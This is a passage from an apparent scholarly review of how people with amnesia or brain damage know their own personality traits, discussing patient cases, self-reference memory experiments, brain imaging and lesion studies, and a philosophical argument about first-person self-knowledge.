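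The reply works even less well for R, the amnesic man who had become more outgoing since his illness but described himself as introverted. Someone who fails to see the harm in shouting may well go on calling himself polite. R's change was not for the worse, though, and he would have had to imagine himself chatting happily to strangers and not recognise this as sociable. It seems more likely that he was relying on an old opinion. (His brain damage was extensive, so he may also have lost whatever simulation requires.)

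### Simulating without being able to imagine events

Many people with amnesia have trouble imagining events as well as remembering them. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, report that neither K.C. nor D.B. could imagine his own future. In a 2007 study they describe, patients with damage to both hippocampi struggled to imagine lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Their scenes were less vivid than healthy people's and came in disconnected fragments, even when they were given all the components. The patients could still vividly imagine single objects, so they were able to simulate some things.

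There are exceptions. One densely amnesic man, P01, had lost half the volume of each hippocampus but could still construct scenes, apparently using the remaining tissue in the right one. People with developmental amnesia often can too, though Mullally and Maguire suspect that they piece the scenes together laboriously from general knowledge. D.B. and K.C., the important cases here, were not exceptions.

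Juskenaite and colleagues answer that a patient can simulate a situation without picturing a particular place or following an event as it unfolds. He briefly holds the bare situation in mind and notices how he feels about it. H.M., who became amnesic after surgery for epilepsy, perhaps answered in this way when someone asked what he would do the next day. He replied "whatever is beneficial", without offering a plan or event.

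Some evidence suggests that people can keep their inclinations after losing the ability to imagine events. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014) reports that K.C. was willing to give up a smaller, sooner reward for a larger, later one, although he could not picture himself receiving either. In a doctoral thesis, De Luca likewise found that a patient with retrograde amnesia needed memory for events to imagine personal future events, but needed it less to make decisions about the future. Nobody has shown that these patients could turn their preferences into trait ratings, but researchers could easily ask someone like K.C. how patient he is and compare his answer with his choices about delayed rewards.

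The closest evidence comes from *Mental simulation of future scenarios in transient global amnesia*, an earlier study led by Juskenaite. It tested 11 people during an episode of transient global amnesia, a severe but temporary loss of memory. They described fewer future events than healthy people did when they chose their own topics, and those events were less related to their personal goals. But all of them could imagine a common situation happening in the future when given a short description of it.

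This shows that people can imagine ordinary situations during severe amnesia, which the simulation account requires. But the researchers attribute the success partly to preserved general knowledge and reasoning, and a patient can infer from general knowledge how such situations usually go, not how he in particular would behave. The link to personal goals, which make up the working self, was impaired. If patients lose that link even when they imagine common situations, their simulated answers should all resemble an average person's. D.B.'s answers matched his daughter's description of him much better than they matched other families' descriptions of their parents, so they did not fit this prediction.

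### Hearing it from other people

Patients may also repeat what others tell them about their personality. Juskenaite and colleagues describe direct and indirect feedback from other people as the main source of anyone's self-opinion. This explanation is largely compatible with the summary account, since it describes another way the summary could be filled in.

Feedback is a poor explanation of R's mistake, because his mother and sister thought him outgoing and could have told him so. It better explains K.C.'s ratings, since his only informant was the mother he lived with. Any feedback D.B. relied on must have come mostly from before his heart attack, because he could retain so little afterwards. That would not explain why he knew what his family said about him but not what they said about his daughter. Perhaps people hear more about their own faults than about other people's.

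### Testing people soon after a change

Juskenaite and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish simulation from the other explanations. Researchers would ask patients whose personality had just changed to rate themselves before they had time to learn about the change. A stored summary would still describe the old personality, so accurate ratings would have to come from simulation. In 2016 they knew of no study that had done this, and no later one is known. *Self-awareness in Transient Global Amnesia* (2021) followed 27 patients from the acute stage through recovery with questionnaires about self-awareness, but did not study personality change.

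It would be hard to decide when the patient should rate himself. Sherman and Klein's students seemed to form an opinion of Bob from one strikingly kind act, so a patient who threw a cup at a nurse might revise his opinion of himself within a day. Waiting also gives relatives a chance to comment on the change. But behaviour may be erratic in the first days after a brain injury, and simulation is supposed to work only when behaviour is stable. Relatives would also need time to get to know the new personality, but they could rate it weeks after the patient had rated himself.

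Failure would also be much less informative than success, because a patient who still has a summary of his old personality may consult it out of habit, even if he could have simulated the right answer.

A patient who cannot learn new facts about himself gives researchers more time to run the test, because his summary of his own personality stays out of date for years. *Who Are You?* reports a test close to this one, and its results went against the simulation explanation. The ideal patient would also have lost his old opinion of himself, leaving him nothing to consult, but it is unclear how researchers could confirm that without asking him what he is like.

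Repeated testing would help distinguish these explanations in patients who can still learn. A patient who simulates should describe his new personality correctly from the first session. If he is revising a summary, his ratings should drift towards the new personality over weeks or months, and faster for traits he displays every day. A sudden improvement after a family visit would suggest that somebody had told him what he is like now.

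## Memory for words judged about oneself

People who decide whether the word "stubborn" describes them will probably remember the word better than if they had only decided what it means. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. The usual explanation is that judging themselves connects the word to what they already know about their own character. If that knowledge survives amnesia, it may still help a patient remember words judged this way, and researchers can look for this without needing a relative's ratings. But the test works only in patients who can still learn something, which rules out the most severe cases.

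### Forty adjectives and four questions

In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information* (1977), Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker showed 32 students 40 adjectives, one at a time. Before each adjective, the students saw one of four yes-or-no questions, which they then answered about that adjective. Each question was used for ten adjectives. Nobody had mentioned a memory test, but afterwards the students had three minutes to write down all the adjectives they could remember.

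| Question about the adjective | Average number recalled, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Is it in big letters? | 0.34 |
| Does it rhyme with this word? | 0.68 |
| Does it mean the same as this word? | 1.33 |
| Does it describe you? | 2.84 |

The extra time students spent on the question about themselves does not seem to explain why they remembered those words better. Among words with the same question, they remembered the ones they had judged slowly no better than the ones they had judged quickly. They had also said yes more often when judging themselves, and people tend to remember words they have said yes to. After the researchers adjusted for this, students still recalled 30% of the words they had judged about themselves and 13% of those they had judged for meaning. In a second experiment, 27 students judged whether some words were meaningful to them, instead of looking for synonyms. They recalled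 19% of those words and 32% of the ones they had judged about themselves.

### Why judging oneself helps

Rogers and colleagues thought that the self was an unusually rich and powerful structure in memory. According to Klein and colleagues, results like Rogers's persuaded a number of investigators that the self must have special properties. But *Emotion and the self* reports that Bower and Gilligan found in 1979 that people remembered words just as well after judging whether the words described their mothers as after judging whether the words described themselves. Perhaps judging words about anyone we know well has the same effect on memory.

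Two ordinary processes could produce the effect. Elaboration connects a word to other things a person knows, which gives her more ways to recall it. Organisation connects the words on the list to one another. If she has grouped "stubborn" and "proud" as words that describe her, remembering one may remind her of the other.

*The Self-Reference Effect in Memory* (Symons and Johnson, 1997) describes how Klein and Loftus tried to separate the effects of elaboration and organisation on memory. When the words on a list are obviously related, people organise them anyway, so elaboration helps memory more than organisation does. The reverse is true for unrelated words. Judging whether words described oneself worked like elaboration on the related lists and like organisation on the unrelated ones, so it apparently involves both.

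Symons and Johnson also pooled 129 comparisons from earlier studies. They expressed each as *d*, the difference between the average memory scores for the two tasks divided by the standard deviation. Judging oneself had an overall advantage of 0.50, but its size depended heavily on the task it was compared with.

| Task compared with judging oneself | Advantage of judging oneself (*d*) | 95% interval |
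|---|---|---|
| All tasks about the word itself, such as finding synonyms | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Judging how desirable the trait is | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.37 |
| All tasks about another person | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Tasks about someone close, such as one's mother | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| Tasks about someone less close | 0.41 | 0.34 to 0.49 |

People remember words judged about themselves slightly better than even words judged about their mother. That could be because they know more about themselves and think about themselves more often, so the advantage doesn't require a special kind of memory. Gillihan and Farah reviewed a much wider range of evidence in *Is Self Special?* and likewise concluded that many claims for the self's special status were premature.

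The second row of the table is a bigger problem for amnesia research. Deciding whether it is good to be generous helps people remember the word "generous" nearly as well as deciding whether they are generous themselves, and it requires no self-knowledge. A patient who had no idea what he was like might say yes to every flattering word. He would still be thinking about whether each trait was desirable, so he might well remember those words better than words he had matched with synonyms. He would then show a self-reference effect without using any knowledge of himself.

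### Patients who imagine themselves

Matthew Grilli and Elizabeth Glisky have studied a variant called self-imagining, in which people imagine an event from their own point of view. In *The Self-Imagination Effect* (2011), they asked 16 people with memory problems after brain damage to learn word pairs in four ways: by forming a visual image, by elaborating on the meaning, by imagining another person in an event, and by imagining themselves in one. When patients later saw one word of each pair, they remembered the other best if they had learned the pair by self-imagining. The advantage remained after half an hour and did not depend on how good a patient's memory was.

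Because imagining oneself worked better than imagining someone else, the benefit can't come only from making up a vivid scene. It is less clear which aspect of the self is responsible, because a patient can imagine himself slipping on a wet floor without knowing whether he is shy or stubborn.

A later experiment comes closer to trait knowledge. Grilli and Glisky (2013), in *Imagining a better memory*, tested free recall, in which people produce the words without any cue. The experiment included 15 patients and 15 healthy people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Imagination Can Enhance Memory in Healthy and Memory-Impaired Individuals*. Self-imagining again worked best in both groups. The researchers also compared two more traditional ways of relating material to oneself. Patients did better when they relied on general self-knowledge than when they relied on remembered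 events from their lives, while healthy people showed no such difference.

We would expect this result if the patients had kept their trait knowledge but lost their memories of many events. But it may show only that searching for a missing memory is a bad way to learn a word. To show that general self-knowledge helped, we would need to find that the patients remembered more words when they used it than when they used a good strategy unrelated to themselves.

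Self-imagining may also help in daily life. In *Imagine that*, people with memory problems had to remember to do something later, during a general knowledge test. They did better if they had imagined themselves doing it than if they had repeated the instruction. This is encouraging for rehabilitation, but repetition is a weak strategy to compare it with, and we can learn little about the self from this result.

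The simulation account requires that patients be able to imagine themselves acting, and many of these patients evidently could. But not all of them were severely amnesic, and nobody asked them to work out their traits from what they imagined.

### G.A. and the things he owned

Results from G.A., a man with severe amnesia who also had trouble with general knowledge, count against the idea that self-reference is just a good form of elaboration. Sui and Humphreys (2013), in *Self-referential processing is distinct from semantic elaboration*, trained him to associate items with himself or with a familiar other person. In one experiment he decided who owned each item, and in another he evaluated the items in relation to himself or the other person. In both he later remembered the items connected with himself better, much as healthy people did.

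G.A. then sorted items by meaning or judged their physical size. Healthy people remembered items better when they had sorted them by meaning, but G.A. got almost no benefit. He therefore seemed to gain from connecting something to himself even though thinking about its meaning barely helped him. This resembles D.B.'s case, in which trait self-knowledge held up better than general knowledge.

The resemblance is weaker for the ownership experiment. As *Self-reference promotes vocabulary learning in a foreign language* explains, labelling an item as someone's own improves that person's memory for it even without an explicit link to self-knowledge. A man can pay more attention to a mug when he hears that it is his without knowing that he is generous. In *Motivated semantic control*, ten patients with semantic aphasia, who have trouble using what they know about meanings, recognised pictures allocated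 to them better than pictures allocated to someone else, but self-reference did not improve the accuracy of their judgements about meaning. The second experiment with G.A. is better evidence about his self-concept, but evaluating things in relation to oneself is not the same as knowing one's character.

### S.G. and the television presenter

S.G., an Italian painter, was 43 when his heart stopped in 2010. At first he could not recall his job or any event from his life. He relearned many of the facts, including that he was married with two daughters, but in a detailed interview he could describe only two events: his brother's stillbirth and a recent car accident. He described his condition as "being born again, a new me".

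Stendardi and colleagues expected that someone who could not remember his past would not show a self-reference effect. S.G. judged how well 18 adjectives described him now and how well another 18 described Gerry Scotti, a well-known Italian television presenter of about his age. For 18 more, he judged whether the trait was positive or negative. He also judged what he and Scotti would be like in ten years. About 15 minutes later, he had to pick out the 90 words he had seen, which were mixed with 90 new ones. The researchers compared him with healthy men and with two stroke patients, A.T. and M.R., who had weak memory for new material but could remember their pasts.

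Each score in the table is the proportion of studied words a person recognised minus the proportion of new words he wrongly said he had seen. A score of zero means he could not tell studied words from new ones.

| | Judged about himself now | Judged about the presenter now | Judged positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.G. | .04 | .10 | −.01 |
| Healthy men of S.G.'s age | .54 | .26 | .44 |
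| A.T. | .10 | −.12 | −.01 |
| M.R. | −.02 | −.19 | −.02 |
| Healthy men of A.T.'s and M.R.'s age | .46 | .29 | .42 |

S.G. remembered the words about himself slightly worse than those about the presenter, while healthy men his age remembered the words about themselves much better. The researchers concluded that retrograde amnesia had weakened his self-concept. They considered the self-reference effect normal in A.T. and M.R., which would mean that poor memory for new material did not explain its absence in S.G.

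The scores do not support this very well. S.G. recognised almost nothing in any condition, so his scores could hardly show better memory for one condition than another. The two stroke patients had the same problem. M.R. was no better than chance on the words he had judged about himself, and his apparent advantage for them arose only because he did even worse on the words about the presenter. Since the new words were the same for every condition, the differences depend only on how many studied words each patient recognised. Out of 18, S.G. recognised one fewer when he had judged himself, M.R. three more and A.T. four more. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

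The researchers also used one-tailed tests. For present traits, the difference between S.G.'s effect and the healthy men's had a p-value of .04, which would be about .09 on a two-tailed test. The result for future traits was stronger (.02, or about .04 two-tailed).

S.G.'s lower certainty about his traits is separate evidence of a weakened self-concept, and a floor effect on the memory test cannot explain it. His average certainty about his present traits was 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.12 for healthy men. But M.R., who remembered his past, was about as uncertain, at 2.56. The researchers suggest that M.R.'s uncertainty came from damage to his insula, a region involved in introspection. That is possible, but S.G. also had brain damage, and the researchers think that damage to regions including the hippocampus and posterior cingulate cortex probably caused both his amnesia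 and his missing self-reference effect. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex can also abolish the effect. If the researchers are right, S.G.'s memory loss may not be what weakened his self-concept.

Even if S.G. did lose self-knowledge, that would not contradict D.B.'s case. S.G. had lost facts about himself as well as events, so his injury may have destroyed his trait summaries too. The study included no ratings of his personality from his wife or anyone else who knew him, so we can't tell whether he was wrong about his traits or only unsure of them.

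### Early memory decline and Alzheimer's disease

The effect can persist in people with milder memory loss. In *Self-referential processing improves memory for narrative information in healthy aging*, 20 people with the amnestic form of mild cognitive impairment, which mainly affects memory, and 30 healthy older people studied short stories. They related some of the material to themselves and processed the rest for its meaning or its surface features. Both groups later recognised more details from the material they had related to themselves.

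They were also more likely to recollect those details, that is, to vividly re-experience them. People can recognise a word just because it feels familiar, without recollecting it. Stendardi and colleagues mention another patient with retrograde amnesia, M.L., who could tell studied words from new ones but relived seeing them less often than healthy people did. If self-reference increases only familiarity, it may help a patient without involving episodic memory.

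Findings in Alzheimer's disease conflict. Patients in the later stages may remember too few words for any effect to appear, as with S.G., while those in the early stages may learn enough to show one. Even a positive result would not answer the main question about K.R., because her settled picture of herself, though years out of date, should connect words together as well as a current one.

### Guessing and the type of memory test

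Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that shows how self-knowledge can be mistaken for memory. People rated themselves on 84 adjectives and, two and a half months later, studied half of them. When they tried to pick out the studied words from the full list, they were more likely to wrongly recognise a word they had not studied if it described them well. An amnesic patient who says he has seen every word that describes him will therefore get some right even if he remembers none of them.

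This bias should not create a self-reference effect if researchers assign the words to tasks at random, because each task will get about as many words that sound like him. It does matter if they compare the words he accepted as descriptions of himself with the words he rejected. It can also distort a single case by chance, since 18 words judged about a television presenter may happen to include more that sound like the patient than 18 words judged about himself.

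The type of memory test also affects the size of the advantage for words judged about oneself, but the direction depends on the comparison task. In Symons and Johnson's analysis, the advantage over tasks about the word itself was 0.69 for free recall but only 0.21 for recognition, though just four comparisons used recognition. The advantage over tasks about another person was 0.28 for free recall and 0.50 for recognition. S.G. took a recognition test with a presenter as the comparison, which should favour a large effect in healthy people. The healthy participants did remember words about themselves much better than words about the presenter, but only a little better than words they had judged positive or negative. If the researchers had used the positive-or-negative task as the main comparison, the normal effect would have been too small to show clearly whether S.G. lacked it.

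A small self-reference effect is not a reliable sign of poor self-knowledge. *The self-reference effect as a behavioral indicator of identity disturbances* cites studies linking smaller effects to older age and to non-Western cultures, but this is no reason to conclude that people in those groups do not know what they are like. Conversely, researchers often describe autistic people as having less psychological self-knowledge, but Lind, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *The Self-Reference Effect on Memory Is Not Diminished in Autism*, found no reduction in the effect across three experiments.

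A large effect also does not mean that someone's self-knowledge is accurate. The invented father who rated himself patient and not at all stubborn, though his daughter disagreed, has a firm opinion of himself that he has probably used for years. Judging whether "patient" describes him should help him remember the word as much as it would help a man who really was patient.

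## Brain damage and brain imaging: medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus

Neuroscientists commonly hold that people need the medial prefrontal cortex, but not the hippocampus, to judge their own traits. Evidence for the role of the medial prefrontal cortex first came from brain scans of healthy people, and evidence that the hippocampus is unnecessary came from amnesic patients. Two patients' cases are hard to reconcile with this view. One man lost his knowledge of his own traits after damage to his temporal lobes. Another still rates himself consistently although an infection destroyed much of his medial prefrontal cortex.

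### Judging traits in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in nerve cell activity. The whole brain is always active to some degree, so researchers compare two tasks that ideally differ only in the process they want to study. In 2002 Kelley and colleagues gave people three tasks with trait words: judging whether a word described themselves, judging whether it described another person, and judging something about the word itself. The medial prefrontal cortex was active only when people judged themselves.

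*On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* (D'Argembeau, 2013) reports that several dozen studies have since used this method. In two meta-analyses, the medial prefrontal cortex was the region most consistently active when people judged their own traits. Its lower part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was more active when people judged themselves than when they judged others.

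That difference is less consistent when the other person is a friend. According to D'Argembeau, some studies found more activity for oneself than for someone close, while others found about the same amount. In one experiment, people who thought they resembled their best friend showed a smaller difference. *Involvement of cortical midline structures in the processing of autobiographical information* reports no region that was more active for one's own traits than for another person's. The region may therefore respond to people who matter to us as well as to ourselves.

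Imaging gives little reason to leave out the hippocampus. D'Argembeau lists parts of the medial temporal lobe among the regions commonly active when people think about themselves, though his list covers remembering events as well as judging traits.

### Personal value and importance

D'Argembeau proposes that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex assigns personal value to whatever a person is thinking about. Activity there also tracks how much people value money, food and other goods. In one experiment he describes, participants sorted pictures of objects into a basket labelled "mine" or one labelled "Alex", and imagined owning the objects in the "mine" basket. The region was more active for their own objects, and this activity overlapped with the activity seen when they judged their own traits. Imagining that one owns an object gives no information about one's personality, so self-knowledge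 can't explain the response to the objects.

If D’Argembeau is right, a man with damage to this region might still know that he is stubborn but not care much about it.

A characteristic can describe someone perfectly without being important to her. Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, used this fact to find out which of the two the region's activity reflects. They scanned 28 students at a Japanese university while the students said whether each of 40 words or phrases described them. The students had already rated each item from 1 to 7 for how well it described them and how important it was to their identity. Here are three items with invented ratings:

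| Item | How well it describes her | How important it is to her |
|---|---|---|
| Family-oriented | 7 | 7 |
| Right-handed | 7 | 1 |
| Good singer | 2 | 7 |

The researchers examined the pattern of activity within small patches of the brain. If a patch reflects how well items describe this student, "family-oriented" and "right-handed" should produce similar patterns. If it reflects importance, the pattern for "family-oriented" should instead resemble the one for "good singer". The researchers tested which ratings predicted how similar the patterns were across all 780 pairs of the 40 items. They adjusted for other differences, such as how pleasant and familiar the items were and how strongly they evoked memories.

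In the medial prefrontal cortex, an item's importance predicted the patterns, but its descriptiveness did not. A second experiment with 35 students gave the same result. Those students also judged a close friend, and an item's importance to the friend's identity did not predict the patterns.

The location is less certain than the effect. In each experiment, the area that tracked importance contained about 300 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, but the two areas shared only 25. Levorsen and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how this region is organised. They also found that overall activity did not rise with importance, although D'Argembeau had cited such a rise in support of his proposal. Their items included softball teams, Twitter and earthquakes, so the results concern people's self-image in general more than their traits.

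The analysis may have missed information about descriptiveness in the medial prefrontal cortex. The students clearly knew which items described them, since their answers in the scanner correlated at .83 with their earlier ratings. Yet the researchers found no brain region whose patterns tracked descriptiveness. The brain must hold that knowledge somewhere, so the method evidently failed to detect it.

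Even a clear brain imaging result would not show that people need the medial prefrontal cortex to judge their own traits. Suppose a woman feels a little proud whenever she judges herself to be kind, and the pride causes the activity in this region. Without the region, she might feel no pride and still give the same answer. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a region is unimportant because it is equally active in two tasks, when it may be essential to both. Patients who have lost the medial prefrontal cortex provide a better test.

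### J.S. and his nurse

The best evidence that knowing one's own personality involves the medial prefrontal cortex comes from J.S., the patient whose pattern was the reverse of D.B.'s. An aneurysm, a weak and bulging section of an artery, had led to damage on both sides of his medial prefrontal cortex. Marquine and colleagues had him rate himself twice on the same trait words. A nurse who had known him for five years also rated him. Compared with healthy people, J.S. rated himself much less consistently and agreed much less with his informant.

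J.S. then rated the nurse. This time his answers were as consistent as healthy people's ratings of someone they knew, and they agreed with the nurse's self-ratings about as well. He therefore understood the words, could use the scale and had learned what another person was like. Like most people, he still preferred flattering descriptions of himself to unflattering ones.

Damage to this region often changes people's personalities, so J.S. might have been describing his personality before the damage. That would explain why his answers differed from the nurse's, but not why they were inconsistent with each other. K.R.'s knowledge of herself was out of date, yet she gave much the same answers two weeks apart. J.S. seems to have had no settled opinion of himself, or no reliable way of accessing it.

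### Two group studies of ventromedial damage

J.S. is only one patient, so his result could reflect something unusual about him. Stendardi, Biscotto and colleagues (2021), in *Present and future self in memory*, tested seven men with ventromedial damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. They used the same procedure and scoring as in the study of S.G., and participants judged trait words in relation to themselves or a television presenter. The memory scores below combine judgements about the present and ten years ahead.

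| | Memory for words about oneself | Memory for words about the presenter | Certainty about own traits (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | .09 | .09 | 2.64 |
| Damage elsewhere | .20 | .06 | 3.25 |
| Healthy | .46 | .26 | 3.05 |

The patients with ventromedial damage showed no self-reference effect. As with S.G., this result is hard to interpret because they recognised very few words of any kind. The other patients also had poor memories but still did better on words about themselves, so poor memory alone is a less likely explanation here than it was for S.G. It remains possible, because the two patient groups did not differ reliably in their memory for words about themselves.

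The study also roughly tests D'Argembeau's proposal. Participants rated how important it was to them to have or lack each trait. Patients with ventromedial damage gave lower ratings than healthy people (2.73 against 3.13), but their ratings were not reliably lower than those of patients with damage elsewhere (2.87). They were also less certain of their traits than either group. The damage therefore seems to have made them less sure of what they were like, but there is only weak evidence that they cared less about it.

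A missing self-reference effect is indirect evidence, because a patient may know himself well and still be bad at learning words. In a 2023 study, Stendardi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to rate the same things twice. Six patients with ventromedial damage rated from 1 to 9 how likely they and a friend were to do each of 100 things, such as walking to work or eating a croissant. They repeated the ratings about a week later. The table shows how many points the ratings changed on average.

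| | Ratings of oneself | Ratings of a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| Healthy | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Most people's answers about themselves changed less between the two sessions than their answers about a friend, but this was not true of the patients with ventromedial damage. In the other two groups, answers that people felt sure of also changed less. The ventromedial group showed this pattern in answers about the friend, but there was no reliable sign of it in answers about themselves.

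This agrees with J.S.'s inconsistency, although the questions were about activities and nobody checked whether the answers were accurate. His inconsistency could also reflect changing preferences, since D'Argembeau cites evidence that damage to this region disturbs how people value things. A man whose liking for croissants changes from week to week will give inconsistent answers even if he knows himself perfectly well. A diary of what the patients did between sessions would help show whether their opinions or their habits were unstable.

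### What the tests of R show

Philippi and colleagues report that R, the amnesic man who had become more outgoing but still described himself as introverted, has lost all of his right medial prefrontal cortex and part of his left. The remaining tissue on the left looks abnormal on scans. They nevertheless concluded that his self-awareness was largely intact. D'Argembeau takes the case as a sign that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may not be what forms people's ideas of themselves.

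Much of the evidence for R's self-awareness comes from tests that someone could pass without knowing anything about his own character. In one test, an experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on R's nose. When R looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he noticed it and wiped it off. In another, he felt more ticklish when the experimenter tickled him than when he tickled himself.

R rated himself on 270 trait words, but no relative rated him on them, so those ratings can't show whether he was accurate. He also completed the Big Five Inventory, and his mother and sister completed it about him, so his answers can be compared with theirs. On that questionnaire, R passed the reliability test that J.S. failed, but did poorly on accuracy.

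Stendardi and colleagues (2023) count R's disagreement with his relatives as further evidence that medial prefrontal damage impairs trait self-knowledge. This is doubtful, because the infection also destroyed his medial temporal lobes. The seven patients in *Who Are You?*, chosen for their medial temporal damage, made the same kind of mistake. R may have been wrong about himself because he could not update his opinion.

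It is harder to explain why R was consistent and J.S. was not. Both men have more damage on the right than on the left, so the side of the damage does not obviously explain the difference. R might still use what remains of his left medial prefrontal cortex. But Philippi and colleagues scanned an undamaged region at the back of his brain that normally works closely with the medial prefrontal cortex, and found that its activity was correlated with activity in only a small part of that cortex.

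Other regions may also have taken over in the decades since his illness. Philippi and colleagues reply that carers thought basic aspects of his self-awareness were intact within two weeks, but those informal reports are weak evidence about trait ratings. They also reply, correctly, that if other regions can take over, the damaged ones are not strictly necessary. Most people could still use the medial prefrontal cortex, however.

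Philippi and colleagues do not report giving R the two tests that would make the comparison fairer: rating another person, as J.S. did, and a test of the self-reference effect. They expected R to lack the effect because an earlier group of patients with medial prefrontal damage had lacked it. If he did lack it but still rated himself consistently, that would be good evidence that the effect is a poor measure of whether someone has a settled view of himself.

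### Temporal-lobe damage and lost trait knowledge

To show that people can judge their traits without the hippocampus, researchers need patients whose hippocampus is known to be badly damaged. D.B. is less helpful here than on the question of memory, because his scans showed only slight brain shrinkage. K.C. had lost much but not all of his hippocampus. R is a stronger case, since he lost the whole medial temporal lobe on both sides and still has a stable opinion of himself. Grilli and Verfaellie concluded from their 2014 review that people do not need this region to retrieve knowledge of their traits.

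Eight years later, the same two psychologists helped report a patient who did not fit that conclusion. *Autobiographical memory unknown* (Wank, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes a man whose strokes caused extensive damage to both medial temporal lobes but spared his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He had severe amnesia for events and for facts about his life. He also did poorly at rating his own personality, both at the time and as it had been before the strokes. Yet he understood what trait words meant and could rate another person reliably and accurately.

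He was also wrong about his former personality, so an out-of-date opinion of himself can't explain this. His results look much like J.S.'s, although his damage was in a different part of the brain. He is a counterexample to what Levorsen and colleagues wrote in 2023, which was that, to their knowledge, only medial prefrontal damage impaired people's knowledge of their own traits.

Wank and colleagues suggest that people use facts tied to particular times and places when they judge their traits, and need the medial temporal lobe to store and retrieve those facts. D.B.'s case is a problem for this explanation, because he had lost many such facts but still rated himself normally. Perhaps he had kept just enough of them to judge his traits, or had kept more of his temporal lobes.

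Wank (2022), in *The Dynamics and Organization of Autobiographical Memory*, develops the idea further with a second patient, a woman with damage to both medial temporal lobes and parts of the prefrontal cortex. She too was wrong about her present and former traits. Unlike the man, she also could not reliably rate someone she knew well, which Wank links to damage in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and had trouble accessing her idea of herself, which Wank links to damage in the lower part.

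In Wank's model, trait knowledge has two components. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex supports a person's general idea of himself, and the medial temporal lobe supplies the facts about his life that this idea draws on. Losing either should impair his trait ratings. The model accounts for J.S. and the man with the strokes, but R has severe damage to both regions and should do worse than either, yet his ratings are as stable as a healthy person's. R did keep memories from childhood and early adulthood, so he may have had facts to draw on that the man with the strokes did not.

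Damage elsewhere in the temporal lobe can spare trait knowledge. *The contribution of the left anterior ventrolateral temporal lobe to the retrieval of personal semantics* (2018) compares two patients with damage near the front of the temporal lobe, MK on the left and DW on the right. Both had impaired memory for events but still knew their own traits. DW also remembered autobiographical facts, but MK had lost even those not tied to a time or place.

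MK's case complicates Grilli and Verfaellie's explanation that trait knowledge survives amnesia because it is abstract. MK's missing facts were abstract in the same sense, so abstractness alone did not protect them. This supports the suspicion, first prompted by D.B.'s case, that the brain stores knowledge of one's traits at least partly apart from other facts about oneself.

### Why a lesion rarely isolates one region

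Strokes and ruptured aneurysms damage the areas supplied by the affected artery, and infections spread across the boundaries between brain regions. Every patient with ventromedial damage in Stendardi's two studies had a ruptured aneurysm on the same artery, as did J.S. If such aneurysms also tend to damage another structure, many of these patients will have both kinds of damage, and testing more of them won't show which structure is responsible.

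Comparing patients who have ventromedial prefrontal damage with other brain-damaged patients helps, but the groups were not closely matched for lesion size. The ventromedial lesions averaged 57 cubic centimetres in the 2021 study and 54 in the 2023 study, while the other patients' lesions averaged 33 and 28. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only six to eight people in each group, a real effect of lesion size could easily go undetected.

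Damage can also cut the fibres that connect distant regions, so a patient might lose the use of knowledge stored in healthy tissue. If judging one's traits requires the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporal lobes to work together, damage to either, or to the fibres between them, could produce the same result. That might be why J.S. resembles the man with the strokes. R again doesn't fit this explanation, since his scans show widespread damage to these fibres as well.

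J.S. may even have kept his trait knowledge and lost only reliable access to it. Lesion researchers are still working out what the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributes to retrieval. In *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud*, Cantarella, Pisani and colleagues start from the idea that this region triggers retrieval of personal semantic memory when people think about their past or future, but they say its precise role is unclear.

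If something similar happens when people judge their traits, a patient like J.S. would sometimes answer correctly and sometimes not. Researchers could test this by having him rate the same words in ten or twenty sessions and averaging his ratings. If he still has the knowledge, the errors should partly cancel out, and the average should match what is distinctive in an informant's description of him. If he has lost it, the average should look like a description of any likeable man.

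## Is knowing one's traits without remembering them first-person knowledge?

Suppose an amnesic man and his daughter both say that he is considerate. She knows it from watching him for decades. He cannot recall anything he has ever done, so perhaps he knows it much as she does, as a fact about a certain man who happens to be himself. We can set out this doubt as an argument:

1. To know a trait in the first person, someone must experience the behaviour behind it as his own.
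2. A person who cannot recall any event from his life cannot do this.
3. So he knows his traits only as a biographer would.

Klein, German and colleagues (2004), in *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory*, give the argument some support. They hold that a person knows "I am friendly" in the same way that he knows apples are edible, without re-experiencing anything. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, mention a man with severe retrograde amnesia who knew his life as a biographer would. He had relearned his history from other people, and he said it felt like stories they had told him.

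The first premise is too strict even for healthy people, though. A woman may know that she is patient with children but remember only three or four of the thousands of occasions that showed it, and the priming experiments suggest that she doesn't recall even those when she judges whether she is patient. If the premise were true, most of what people know about their own characters would be third-person knowledge, like a biographer's. A defender of the premise could reply that the woman could recall some occasions if someone asked. That ability lets her defend or correct her opinion, but it is hard to see why it would make her knowledge first-personal when she isn't using it.

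Whether the second premise is true depends on when the experience has to happen. An amnesic man cannot now experience last year's kindness as his own, but he did at the time. Klein, German and colleagues report that D.B. had no obvious trouble reflecting on himself, or feeling that his thoughts and actions were his own and that he caused them. If he formed his opinion of himself as events unfolded, he based it on behaviour that he experienced as his own, which a biographer cannot do. So the second premise is true only if "experience" means later recollection, and in that case the first premise rules out healthy people too.

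The comparison with a biographer also fits D.B. poorly. He described himself far more accurately than his daughter, whereas a biographer of the family should be able to describe both accurately. This difference is only suggestive, since biographers may know one person better than another.

### Three meanings of "first-person"

The argument is hard to assess partly because "first-person knowledge" can mean at least three things:

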